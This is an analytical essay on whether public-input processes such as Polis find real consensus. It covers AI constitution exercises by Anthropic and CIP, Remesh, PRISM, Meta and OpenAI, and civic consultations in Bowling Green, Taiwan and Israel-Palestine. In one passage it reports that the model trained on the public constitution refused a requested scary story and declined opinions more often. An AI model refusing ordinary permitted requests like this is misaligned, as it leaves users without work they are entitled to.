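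The Uber conversation suggests that real pools contain both specific and broad statements, since the groups agreed on requiring liability insurance and also on the general idea of fair regulation. Agreement on specific statements deserves more trust. Short statements can be specific, like the call for a fracking ban that won in New York, but the voting format gives participants no reason to add trade-offs or exceptions.

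Disagreements can return later if the wording is unclear. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* describes work by Hall and Paschal (2026) on prediction markets, where people bet on future events under written rules. When only one of two contracts had led to a dispute, a language model's clarity scores could identify it about three times in four.

A list of agreed principles also leaves open how to combine them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* using "constitutions", which are lists of principles for judging an AI model's answers. They used language models to infer the principles from people's choices between pairs of answers. They then applied each list to new pairs in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, a model judged which answer each principle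 favoured, and the answer favoured by more principles won.

The two methods chose the same answer 73.4% of the time (±4.2 points). Random choices would match 50% of the time, so agreement with the shared list was only about halfway between chance and full agreement. Rewriting weak principles using examples where they had failed raised agreement to 78.4%.

The public had not voted on these principles. Even if every principle were clear, the two methods would sometimes disagree because they can weight the principles differently. The 73% is therefore better evidence that priorities are missing than that the wording is vague. Clifford and colleagues tested wording more directly by having different models apply the same principle. When both models rated a principle as relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time, compared with 80.5% for one model asked twice. Much of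 the disagreement was therefore inconsistency within a single model, and the rest came from different models interpreting the same words differently.

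## Public exercises that wrote rules for AI models

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot. The two organisations then trained a language model on the statements that scored highest. They published an unusual amount of detail, including their reasons for removing statements and the range of scores before they selected any. Other teams have asked the public about AI models in different ways, such as having people choose between a model's answers, and some found much more disagreement. Comparing the exercises helps to show how much agreement depends on the participants and how much on what they are asked to judge.

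In Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, a grader model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle from a written constitution. The chatbot learns from those choices. Anthropic's staff had written the 58 principles behind its Claude models. The public exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, was meant to produce a replacement list.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

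For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company to match the US population on age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because pilots without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. The participants were therefore probably more interested in AI than the average American. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one.

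| Stage | What remained | How the organisers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 1,127 statements | Participants could write whatever they liked, with 21 seed statements as examples |
| Moderation | 275 statements | CIP rejected repeats, nonsense, and hateful, unclear, irrelevant or technically infeasible statements |
| Consensus cut-off | 95 ideas | The researchers took the statements with the highest group-informed consensus |
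| Merging | 75 principles | They combined similar ideas and reworded them as instructions to a model |

Moderators removed about three quarters of the statements, far more than the median of 30% that Gelauff found in open-ended conversations. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), gives two examples of rejected statements. One was a request for a product feature, that the AI use the latest database. The other was a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records, which would probably have divided the participants. Most of the 850 or so rejected statements may well have been repeats or nonsense, but at least a few raised real disputes.

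Many near-repeats got through moderation anyway. Huang and colleagues later merged about 70 statements into roughly half as many. The originals included ten about objectivity, a dozen about honesty and accuracy, and nine about keeping AI subordinate to humans. Anthropic concedes that keeping the repeats would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and is not sure that merging them was the right choice.

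Both accounts say the seed statements are unlikely to have made a material difference to the result. But the final constitution contains recognisable wording from nine of the 21 seeds, including those against torture, threats and racist or sexist remarks. This doesn't prove that the seeds changed the outcome, because participants submitted close variants of several and might have written the same things without the seeds.

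The researchers had tagged eight of the 21 seeds as potentially controversial, on subjects such as free speech, historical injustice and the needs of marginalised communities. None of the eight clearly reached the constitution, although a principle about misinformation resembles the seed on conspiracy theories. Nine of the other 13 seeds did reach it. Participants agreed about most of the pool, but evidently agreed less on statements about known disputes.

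### A cut-off set by length

The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. They took the public's statements in order of score, from the highest down, until they also had 95, because they thought their training method was more likely to work on a list of similar length. The resulting cut-off was a score of 0.723. Polis had found two opinion groups, so a statement at the cut-off had the support of about 85% of each group (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72) or, for example, 95% of one and 76% of the other.

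The number 0.723 therefore doesn't mark a boundary between consensus and dispute. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no true reference point. They say they could have matched the number of principles instead of the number of ideas, or kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight in training.

The median score of the 275 statements was 0.70, which corresponds to about 84% support in each group, so a typical statement missed the constitution by little more than one percentage point. Chance must have decided many of these cases, because the statements had at most about 139 votes each on average, and with that many votes a score near the cut-off would typically be off by about 0.05 in either direction.

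The cut-off removed contested statements too. Huang and colleagues give two conflicting statements as examples of public statements that failed for lack of consensus. Under one, the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights. Under the other, it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. But both came from the researchers' own list of seed statements (numbers 19 and 20), not from the public.

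Two opposed statements can't both get 85% agreement in each group unless many people agree with both, and if a group is evenly divided, neither will reach that level. A cut-off this high therefore gives a model no guidance on the questions that divide people. Huang and colleagues note that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

The surviving principles are often very general. The 75 listed in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* include choosing the response with "the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "least scary". When the researchers requested a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's principles refused, whereas a model trained on Anthropic's principles wrote one. Most participants presumably didn't want a frightening chatbot, but the researchers hadn't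 asked them about horror stories.

### Agreement before selection

Even if the organisers had kept all 275 statements, they could have reported that both groups supported most of them. Before selection, group-informed consensus ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. These scores contradict any suspicion that the organisers made a divided public look harmonious by choosing which statements to keep.

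They also calculated a polarization index for each statement, using everyone's votes together:

$$\text{polarization} = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{agrees} - \text{disagrees}}{\text{all votes}}\right|$$

The index is 1 when agrees and disagrees are equal and 0 when everyone votes the same way. The median was 0.25. A statement with 85% agreement, 10% disagreement and 5% passes would have this value, because agreement exceeds disagreement by 75 points. Passes also raise the index, so the researchers made a second version that multiplies it by the share of votes that weren't passes. The median of that version was 0.23.

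A low index can also mean that nearly everyone rejected a statement, as may have happened with "AI should be an ordained minister". But the high consensus scores show that most of the low values came from shared support. So the agreement already existed in the pool, and the selection step made it more common in the list.

Near-repeats explain little of the broad support. If about 35 of the 70 merged statements were redundant and all 35 scored above the median, removing them would move the median down fewer than 20 places in the list of 275. The median score would drop somewhat, but most remaining statements would still have broad support.

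Earlier stages could have contributed more. CIP's moderators might have removed divisive statements. Checking this would require reading the roughly 850 rejected statements, which is possible because the organisers published their data before and after processing. Routing is a less likely contributor, because the median counts each statement once however many votes it received, and Gelauff found only a small difference in agreement between statements with few votes and those with many.

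The instructions may have strongly influenced what participants wrote. They asked for rules that the organisers would use to direct a chatbot's behaviour, and the seed statements gave examples such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible." A participant who follows this example will name a virtue. Huang and colleagues say they could have shown people examples of model behaviour to connect the abstract principles to their consequences.

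The voting format affected the numbers. Anthropic says the team debated until launch whether to use All Our Ideas, a pairwise voting tool, and built a prototype before abandoning it. With that tool, the same participants and 275 statements would have produced a ranking of priorities, which nobody could have described as a high level of consensus.

Another possibility is that Americans really do agree about most of what they want from a chatbot. The evidence doesn't support Huang and colleagues' further suggestion that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". They chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, and the two opinion groups were derived from votes on the statements, so those groups may not correspond to political parties. The seed statements on politically contested subjects come closest to testing the suggestion, and most of them failed.

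### Putting the draft to a new vote

In 2023 Konya and colleagues developed three policies for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and vaccine information. For each policy, 250 to 300 Americans discussed the issue on Remesh, and GPT-4 turned the responses with the highest max-min agreement into 30 to 40 draft clauses. The organisers picked 7 to 15 of these, experts revised them, and a second group of the same size gave feedback. To check the result, about 1,000 new people then voted on the finished text.

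| Policy | Support overall | Support in the least supportive group | Support for individual clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | 63–81% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | 76–94% |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% | 64–95% |

The final vote is much better evidence of agreement than the scores that selected the responses. The people who voted had no part in choosing which ideas went forward, so the winner's curse doesn't inflate the result. They also voted on the policy's final wording, after GPT-4, the organisers and the experts had all changed it. The groups were demographic, including political parties, and were fixed in advance. Support for the vaccine policy was lowest among Republicans, at 72%, compared with 87% among Democrats.

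The procedure and the mix of participants may still have raised support. Participants read background material and arguments for and against before voting, and the share in favour rose after they had reviewed each clause. Konya and colleagues report that their samples were more excited about AI than the US public. These are modest reservations, though, and three quarters of a reasonably representative sample supported each text.

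The vote doesn't measure how much of the issue the text covers. No clause in the vaccine policy addresses whether an assistant should encourage people to get vaccinated. Konya and colleagues say their process doesn't directly handle questions that need a decision but have no consensus. So the 78% is good evidence of support for a policy on sources, transparency and referrals to doctors, but weak evidence that Americans agree about what AI should say about vaccines.

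Within the policies, the more demanding clauses usually got less support. In the vaccine policy, 94% supported always suggesting a medical professional, while 64% supported presenting a range of peer-reviewed evidence when doctors disagree. In a follow-up exercise, *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) asked about 600 Americans what an AI model's answers on mental health should achieve or avoid, and left mental health experts to write the rules for meeting those objectives. The researchers kept only objectives with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group. The resulting sets of objectives had 96 to 98% support overall and at least 92% in every group.

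They contrast this with 76% support for a mental health policy from the earlier process. Their explanation is that people who want the same outcome can disagree about a rule because they predict different effects. Two people may both want a suicidal user to survive, for example, but disagree about whether a list of helplines would help. On this view, asking people about general objectives reveals agreement that asking about specific rules would miss.

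That is a reasonable defence of general statements, and better than the usual one, because it gives both experts and the public's agreement a definite role. It doesn't account for every disagreement about rules, though, because some people oppose a rule when they weigh two good outcomes differently, and a list of good outcomes won't show that. The comparison between 76% and 96% is also rough, since the two exercises differed in their selection rules as well as in how general the texts were.

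### When people compare answers

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records how 1,500 people born in 75 countries judge language models, and shows both agreement and disagreement among them. Before talking to any model, participants rated the importance of various qualities on a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The average ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. The average rating for reflecting the participant's own values was 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so responses were spread over most of the scale.

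The participants didn't vote on each other's statements, and no moderator or routing formula was involved, so strong agreement on general virtues can arise without Polis. Acquiescence can't be the main cause of that agreement, because the same people gave the question about values a middling score on the same slider.

PRISM also offers evidence on whether people write agreeable statements to please other voters, which the Polis records leave open. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to write, alone, a set of core principles for an AI model. The main themes were factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness, much like those of the public constitution. People evidently produce such principles without an audience when asked for rules that apply to every task. Because that request encourages general answers, the results don't show that participants had no more contentious opinions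 to offer.

Participants then held conversations with 21 language models on subjects of their choice, often controversial ones, and rated up to four answers to their opening message. In the US sample, even the most popular model would win only 45% of the time against three others chosen at random, compared with 25% if people had picked at random. Participants' earlier ratings of general qualities correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers.

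These choices are noisier than votes on a statement, since everyone wrote their own messages and saw different answers. People may also have preferred an answer for its length or layout, and refusals lowered scores, but Kirk and colleagues found that such features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The 45% is a good reason not to expect one model to satisfy everyone, but it doesn't show that the other 55% objected to the winner on principle.

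Meta's researchers tested disagreement about values more directly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests and prepared four answers to each. Two answers reflected opposite values, one was balanced, and the last was a language model's default. If someone is struggling with a loss, for example, one answer might mention the support of their faith and another might give only secular advice.

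For most of the requests, the values came from two scales that political scientists use to compare societies. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression. Zhang and colleagues gave each participant a score from 0 to 1 on each scale, based on the answers they chose. In every country the scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values.

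Some of this spread is due to chance. Each participant saw about seven requests per scale, assuming the requests were split equally between the two scales. With that few, people who picked among the three prepared answers at random would have scores that varied by about 0.15 either side of the middle. The main analysis also left out the times when people preferred the default answer. The survey is convincing evidence that people choose different answers when the options differ in values, but the spread of scores probably overstates how consistently each person favors one side.

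More importantly, Zhang and colleagues found that language models' answers covered a narrow range of values. They gave the same requests to 21 models and had another model judge the values in the answers. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the range that the models covered. Researchers usually collect preferences between answers that a model produces independently. On average, only 15% of sets of four such answers included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that emphasised security. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

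People who prefer a traditional answer can't choose one if nobody offers it. If all four options are secular, their choices will look like differences of style, or like agreement. Zhang and colleagues showed how this affects training. They had a language model pick the answers that best fitted a given value, then fine-tuned a model on those choices. Fine-tuning barely moved the model towards the value when the options were ordinary ones, including PRISM's own. With the deliberately varied options, the trained model's answers fitted the value better than the original model's 70 to 90% of the time.

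This is the clearest evidence in these exercises that the items can hide a disagreement. It comes from answers to chatbots, but Polis statements can hide one too. If everyone who submits a rule about religion writes that the AI should respect all faiths, the votes won't show who wants an answer that mentions God.

### People or items

Changing what people judge is enough to change how much they appear to agree. In PRISM, the same individuals agreed about factuality and disagreed about values. In Collective Constitutional AI, people who supported most of the pool of statements didn't unite behind the seed statements about liberty and collective welfare. Nationality doesn't explain why Collective Constitutional AI found more agreement than PRISM and Meta's survey. Its participants were all Americans, but the American samples in the other two studies, which covered many countries, were also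 divided.

The way participants judge also changed, and these studies don't separate the effects of the two changes. As on All Our Ideas, choosing one answer means rejecting the others, even if the participant finds all four acceptable. This exaggerates conflict, while an agree button can hide it. For example, two people who choose different replies to a grieving user might both be happy with either.

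The PRISM data could help separate them, because participants rated each answer from terrible to perfect before the researchers worked out which one they had chosen. If most people rated several answers highly, much of the disagreement about the best one would be mild. A cleaner test would split one group of people in half and show everyone Meta's four answers. One half would choose a single answer, and the other half would mark each answer as acceptable or not. This would show a developer, for example, whether a religious answer that only 25% of people chose was acceptable to 80% or to 30%.

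For now, both kinds of result seem real. People in these studies widely agree that a chatbot should be accurate, helpful and harmless, but they want different things from it when a request touches on their values. Neither result measures the share of all questions about AI behaviour on which people agree, because the organisers or participants chose the questions in each case.

### What developers have done with the input

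Anthropic trained a research model on the public constitution and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained on the company's own principles. The two performed about equally on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public model showed less stereotyping in all nine categories of a bias test. But its answers to opinion-poll questions were slightly less like those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it refused more often to give an opinion. Leaving the contested statements out of the constitution may well have encouraged these refusals.

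At the time, CIP hoped that developers would build such processes into their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind commercial products. OpenAI has since moved in that direction. Its Model Spec is a public document that defines how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI announced a major revision in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) and reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

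A fuller exercise followed in August. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to requests on subjects where the best behaviour is debatable. OpenAI chose the requests and generated three of the answers to cover different realistic opinions. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

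It would be easy to read the 80% as consensus among the participants, but it measures their agreement with the Spec as one model interpreted it. Suppose the figure refers to pairs of answers, so that each person and the model put 80% of pairs in the same order. Two people could then agree with each other on as few as 60% of pairs, if they differed from the model in different places. If their departures from the model were independent, they would agree on

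$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$$

Agreement with the Spec was high on honesty and fairness. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This fits the familiar pattern in which people share general virtues but disagree about particular cases, and OpenAI saw it only because it had chosen requests that would provoke disagreement.

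OpenAI published the data and turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. Its reviewers considered risks that individual rankings can't reveal, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation. That is sensible, but it means the adopted changes reflect the company's judgment as well as the public's. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether they supported the final proposals, so it has no figure comparable to the 75 to 81% support that Konya and colleagues measured for their finished policies.

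In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes collective alignment as a continuing investment that will help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. The 2025 exercise focused on preferences that participants shared, and OpenAI left their disagreements to future research. Until it does that research, OpenAI will mostly decide the defaults on questions that divide people.

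## Case reports from civic consultations and the critique of computed consensus

In 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, used Polis to ask residents what they wanted. The county expects to grow from about 150,000 people to 233,000 by 2050, so it has to decide where new houses will go and can't leave contested questions for later the way an AI company can.

### Bowling Green's agreed ideas

Doug Gorman, the county's elected head of government, had already set up BG 2050, a planning initiative with about 100 volunteers. BG stands for Bowling Green, the county's main city. The county ran the month-long Polis conversation, What Could BG Be?, with InnoEngine, a local consulting firm, and Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google. According to StateScoop's *Kentucky city wraps AI project collecting community planning feedback*, people responded to an open-ended prompt about what they wanted to see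 in their community over the next 25 years.

To reach people who don't attend meetings, volunteers canvassed soup kitchens, flea markets and the queue at the vehicle licensing office, according to the National Association of Counties' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning*. WKU Herald's *Startup Garden discusses AI's role in the future of Warren County* reports 7,890 participants, 3,940 ideas and 1,034,868 votes. Roughly one in twenty county residents took part. Some accounts say one in ten, but they count only Bowling Green's residents, and the whole county was eligible. By comparison, the county's public meetings usually attract fewer than 200 people.

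Jigsaw's AI tool, Sensemaker, sorted the ideas into topics and measured agreement. According to Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning*, 2,370 ideas had at least 80% agreement. These made up 60% of the total. Popular ideas included bringing medical specialists to the area, so that residents wouldn't have to travel to Nashville, and reusing empty shops. In *How a Kentucky community is using AI*, a report for the American broadcaster PBS, Woodruff and Carlson called the result a reminder that people "aren't as divided as they might seem".

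The 80% is a share of the people who voted on each idea. The average participant voted on 131 ideas, about 3% of the list, and the average idea received 263 votes. With 263 votes, an estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 5 points, if the people who saw the idea were typical. But the percentage pools all voters, so an idea can reach 80% even if a whole opinion group opposes it. The BG2050 data that Blair and colleagues regrouped had only 371 statements, so it can't be the full record of this conversation.

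The unanimous ideas warrant more caution. Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* (2025) lists five that nobody voted against, including beautifying Old Louisville Road. Each had 28 to 58 votes, far below the average. If 5% of participants dislike an idea, there is a 24% chance that 28 voters will include none of them. With 263 voters, the chance is less than one in 500,000. A list of unanimous ideas therefore favours well-liked ideas that few people have voted on. Luck is a much weaker explanation for the 60%, because it moves ideas across the 80% line in both directions.

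The question residents were asked is a better explanation for the agreement. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* describes the conversation as a chance for residents to share their "hopes and dreams". People could ask for a museum, a greenway and a new bus route without saying which taxes should pay for them. Suppose a county can afford ten of 100 equally expensive projects, and 60 of them win 80% support. The vote would rule out 40 projects, but officials would still have to turn down 50 of the 60 popular ones.

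Some of the wishes also compete for the same land. Woodruff and Carlson interviewed a dairy farmer who was watching housing developments replace productive fields, and a homeowner who wanted more affordable housing. If 80% of people want to protect farmland, and 80% of the same people want more housing, at least 60% want both. Much of the conflict is then between wishes held by the same people, who will have to face it when a developer applies to build on a field.

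Other conversations suggest that the 60% is not peculiar to Bowling Green. In Anthropic's public exercise, the median statement had the equivalent of about 84% support in each group, so well over half of an open list of desirable things can get over 80% support on a different subject. An earlier Polis conversation in Bowling Green attracted over 2,000 people in 2018. *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report* concluded that, despite some divisive statements on immigration and LGBTQ rights, people overwhelmingly wanted to talk about things they agreed on.

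Connor reproduces the ten statements from 2018 with the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement, and five of them are about cable or internet service. Many of the 2,370 ideas probably overlap too. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* counts 330 ideas for entertainment venues and activities alone.

The top statement in 2018 called for more development of downtown and the riverfront and won by 144 votes to 3. In 2025, according to Gorman, redeveloping the riverfront received over 80% positive feedback. Participants expressed the same preference in two conversations seven years apart, which is better evidence of lasting agreement than the count of 2,370.

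### What the county did with the votes

Planning staff and InnoEngine later re-sorted the ideas to match the categories of the county's land-use plan. Their *Community Preferences Analysis* (2026) separates ideas that all groups of voters supported from those that all groups disliked and those that divided them. This breakdown is more informative than the 80% figure, and it shows how people voted when ideas mentioned a cost.

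Residents broadly supported bike lanes and trails, but support was more mixed when a project required a major tax increase or took space from cars. They agreed on the need for more affordable housing but disagreed about rent regulation, mandates and tax-based solutions. On energy, they preferred incentives to universal mandates. The analysis summarises groups of ideas without giving vote counts, so it is unclear how much support fell. All these ideas came from one conversation, so the contrast is hard to explain by differences in who took part. If more participants had stated what their ideas would require, fewer than 60% of the ideas would probably have reached 80% agreement.

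During 2025 the BG 2050 volunteers, working in eight groups, reviewed the votes and combined them with their own proposals. InnoEngine merged the groups' reports into nine priorities, which Warren County published in its *BG2050 Strategic Plan* in April 2026. The table compares some of the voting results with the plan's short descriptions of those priorities.

| Subject | Residents' votes, as the analysis summarises them | The plan's priorities |
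|---|---|---|
| Riverfront | Strong support, with nature first | Invest in developing it |
| Business | Strong support for start-ups and small firms, mild support for "tech hub" branding, mostly negative views of AI branding | Attract technology, healthcare and media companies; fund start-ups |
| Getting around | Walkability among the clearest priorities of all; traffic an immediate concern | Solve workforce transportation needs |
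| Farmland and housing | Protect farmland; build in developed areas first | Plan "complete" communities that consider both |
| Attractions | Strong support for museums and family attractions, mixed views of large entertainment projects | Children's museum, larger convention centre and hotel, indoor sports complex |

The plan fits the votes fairly well, but it is hard to tell how much the votes shaped it, because the county had held numerous planning sessions on the riverfront before anyone voted. NACo reports that the results confirmed this work. It also reports the clearest sign of a change, which is that the county is now exploring an amphitheatre there because of residents' feedback. Gorman has also cited the votes in talks with the federal government about funding.

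The draft also reflects the volunteers' own interests. The Bowling Green Daily News' *Gorman talks tech, entrepreneurship* (March 2026) reported that the draft recommended recruiting mid-size technology firms using a talent database run by CREATE, a local nonprofit. CREATE is a client of InnoEngine, according to the WKU Herald. The recommendation seems more likely to have come from the volunteers and their partners than from the public vote, though that doesn't make it a bad one.

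The county has not yet made its decisions about land. Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) announced meetings and surveys, starting in August, on draft goals and on what people want in particular areas. The commission expects to finish the binding part of the work, a new comprehensive plan, by the end of 2027, when residents who agreed on both farmland and housing will see a map.

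### Uber in Taiwan

Taiwan's 2015 consultation dealt with an existing dispute over Uber. Uber's supporters and opponents agreed on liability insurance and, in general terms, on safety and fair regulation, but they disagreed on whether Uber needed more rules.

Officials took the agreed points into a live-streamed meeting with Uber and the taxi industry, and in 2016 the government created a new type of taxi that passengers could book through an app. But Uber's existing service relied on drivers without professional licences, so the legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport to 25 million Taiwan dollars. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 and returned two months later in partnership with licensed car-rental companies. Another rule change in 2019 pushed its drivers towards taxi licences.

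The agreement on insurance was useful to officials, but it left the main dispute open, because a government can require insurance whether it treats Uber's drivers as taxi drivers or gives them a separate permit. In a 2018 talk that Connor quotes, the Polis co-founder Christopher Small said of Taiwan that shared views can bring the sides together once you take out the political manoeuvring and horse-trading. In the Uber case, however, the government settled the two groups' disagreement only after a law, heavy fines and a two-month standoff.

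### A trial in the Netherlands

The Dutch civic association that gave up on Polis had hoped for a position it could present to its city, but it got a list of statements that its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, found unconnected. He told Connor by email that consensus requires "physical discussion". His association began building its own alternative, partly because it worried about data protection on an American platform.

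Connor does not report the trial's question, the number of participants or the statements, so we can't tell whether the association ran it well. A broad question might have produced unrelated answers in any format. The complaint still fairly describes what Polis provides. If residents agree about bins, trees and school hours, the association has learned three things about their views, but it doesn't yet have a programme. Someone has to work out how the three fit together and whether people would still support them as a package.

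### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Polis uses software to sort participants into groups. Konya and colleagues instead defined three groups in advance when they worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organizations, between April and July 2024. The groups were Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Around 100 people took part in separate dialogues, one for each group. Around 120 then joined a shared dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

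In the joint dialogue, participants used Remesh to answer questions, including what they would demand from world leaders and what they would tell residents of the region, and voted on one another's answers. GPT-4 turned the answers with the best bridging scores into short statements, which Israeli and Palestinian reviewers checked. Every participant then voted on every final statement, so predicted votes and routing did not affect the published agreement rates.

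Participants also ranked the five statements in each set. A statement earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. Its score was the average across the three groups.

| Statement, in brief | Agreement in the least supportive group | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| **To world leaders** | | |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 0.88 |
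| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% | 0.27 |
| International fund for a comprehensive solution | 93% | 0.33 |
| Include civil society in peace talks | 94% | 0.29 |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 0.31 |
| **To residents of the region** | | |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 0.50 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 0.47 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 0.49 |
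| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 0.43 |
| Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 0.20 |

The rankings show differences in priority that the agreement rates do not. Agreement with the five demands to world leaders ranged only from 90% to 94%, but participants ranked the ceasefire and hostage release first by a very wide margin. In the second set, the regional coalition had 92% agreement in its least supportive group, but its ranking score was less than half that of any other statement.

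Some of these statements are more than platitudes. Ending the occupation is among the most disputed demands in the conflict, and at least 84% of each group supported it. The three groups were on opposite sides of a war, but their members had already chosen to work for peace. Konya and colleagues warn that the wider Israeli and Palestinian publics may hold more entrenched views. So although agreement across a national divide is hard to reach during a war, the choice of participants made it easier here.

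Konya and colleagues published results on only two of the topics in the joint dialogue, and only statements meant for outside audiences. They withheld each side's separate figures because someone could use them to sow further division. This was sensible, but it means outsiders can't tell how many proposals failed or what the groups disagreed about. The demands went into a joint letter for the alliance to use in its advocacy. Konya and colleagues report no response from the leaders the letter addressed.

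### What organisers' reports can establish

Most of what we know about these consultations comes from people who ran them or made the tools. Small helped create Polis and is the lead author of the main English account of the Uber conversation. Konya works for Remesh. Google Cloud presents the Bowling Green consultation as a customer success story and calls it one of the largest digital town halls in American history, while Jigsaw calls it the largest town hall.

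Such reports are good evidence of what the organisers asked, how many people answered and which statements won. Outsiders can check the totals when the organisers publish the votes. A single accurate report can also prove that something is possible. Before the joint dialogue, many peacebuilders doubted that they could find meaningful common ground. Ten statements then received at least 84% support in every group, which is enough to answer that doubt.

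Effects are much harder to establish. Nobody ran the same planning process in a similar county without a vote, so we don't know which of Warren County's nine priorities would have been different. Organisers often offer satisfaction surveys instead. Google Cloud reports that 83% of residents surveyed expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan. In a how-to guide, Jigsaw reports that 90% of local leaders surveyed felt they understood the community's wishes better. But leaders who had mistaken a list of wishes for a set of priorities would feel the same way.

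Failures are also less likely to be published, because conveners who quietly stop using a tool have little reason to write about it. Connor learned of the Dutch trial because an employee of a Dutch pro-democracy organisation suggested that she contact de la Rive Box. She found no other public criticism like his, but one public complaint among thousands of conversations is weak evidence that few users were unhappy.

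### Connor's critique

Connor, a linguistic anthropologist, argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus". She studied the developers' talks and papers, press coverage and some published votes, so her evidence is stronger on how people describe Polis than on how participants experience it.

Connor starts from the idea that consensus is something people achieve by talking. De la Rive Box held the same view, which has a long history in political theory. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas described public opinion as the product of reasoned discussion among people who treat one another as equals. Connor acknowledges the standard objection that the historical discussions Habermas had in mind admitted few people besides wealthy white men.

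If consensus requires a discussion, most residents will have no part in it. Gorman told Woodruff and Carlson that a typical public meeting draws 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. A homeowner they interviewed said the survey worked because people could fill it in before work or on a break.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a different reply in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He argued that people can agree on an outcome without agreeing on the reasons for it, and that this helps a divided society function. A taxi driver may want Uber drivers to carry insurance so that both face the same costs, while a passenger may want it so that she is compensated after a crash. The government can write the rule without the two of them discussing their theories of fairness. Sunstein also described the reverse case, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires.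 Constitutions often contain such principles, and someone still has to decide the cases. His argument therefore supports treating the insurance requirement as a usable agreement, but gives much less support to treating "fair regulation" as one.

Connor next argues that votes on isolated statements leave out the discussion through which people form opinions. Colin Megill, the other Polis co-founder, has given two reasons for not allowing replies. In 2016 he wrote that removing replies turns opinions into a table, which machines are good at analysing. In 2022 he said that most people on social media read without writing, so a system built on quick votes can involve everyone. Connor emphasises the change in explanation, though both reasons can be true.

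Her best example of what voting omits comes from the peacebuilders' project. Israeli participants had listed justifying the attack of 7 October as something they would not accept from the other side. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed this, some worried that it would forbid any explanation of why the attack happened. The group worked out a distinction between calling the attack morally right, which would cross the line, and analysing its causes, which would not. This distinction came from discussion, and voting could have measured support for it only after somebody had written it down.

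Voting and discussion can be combined, as the peacebuilders did. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, take roughly this position. They call voting on Polis "minimally reflective" because participants do little more than react to other people's thoughts. But they see value in giving a public a picture of itself, provided that people use it as a guide and don't let it dictate what they do. They oppose using such results to make binding decisions.

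Revel and Pénigaud also give some support to Connor's objection to the idea that a consensus already exists for software to find, by pointing out that reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same opinions. Suppose four voters rank three options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. A wins if only first choices count, but if each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, B wins by 9 points to 8. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to identify a single will of the whole group, but it matters less for a statement with 90% support in every group, which is widely accepted under any sensible rule even if its exact rank changes.

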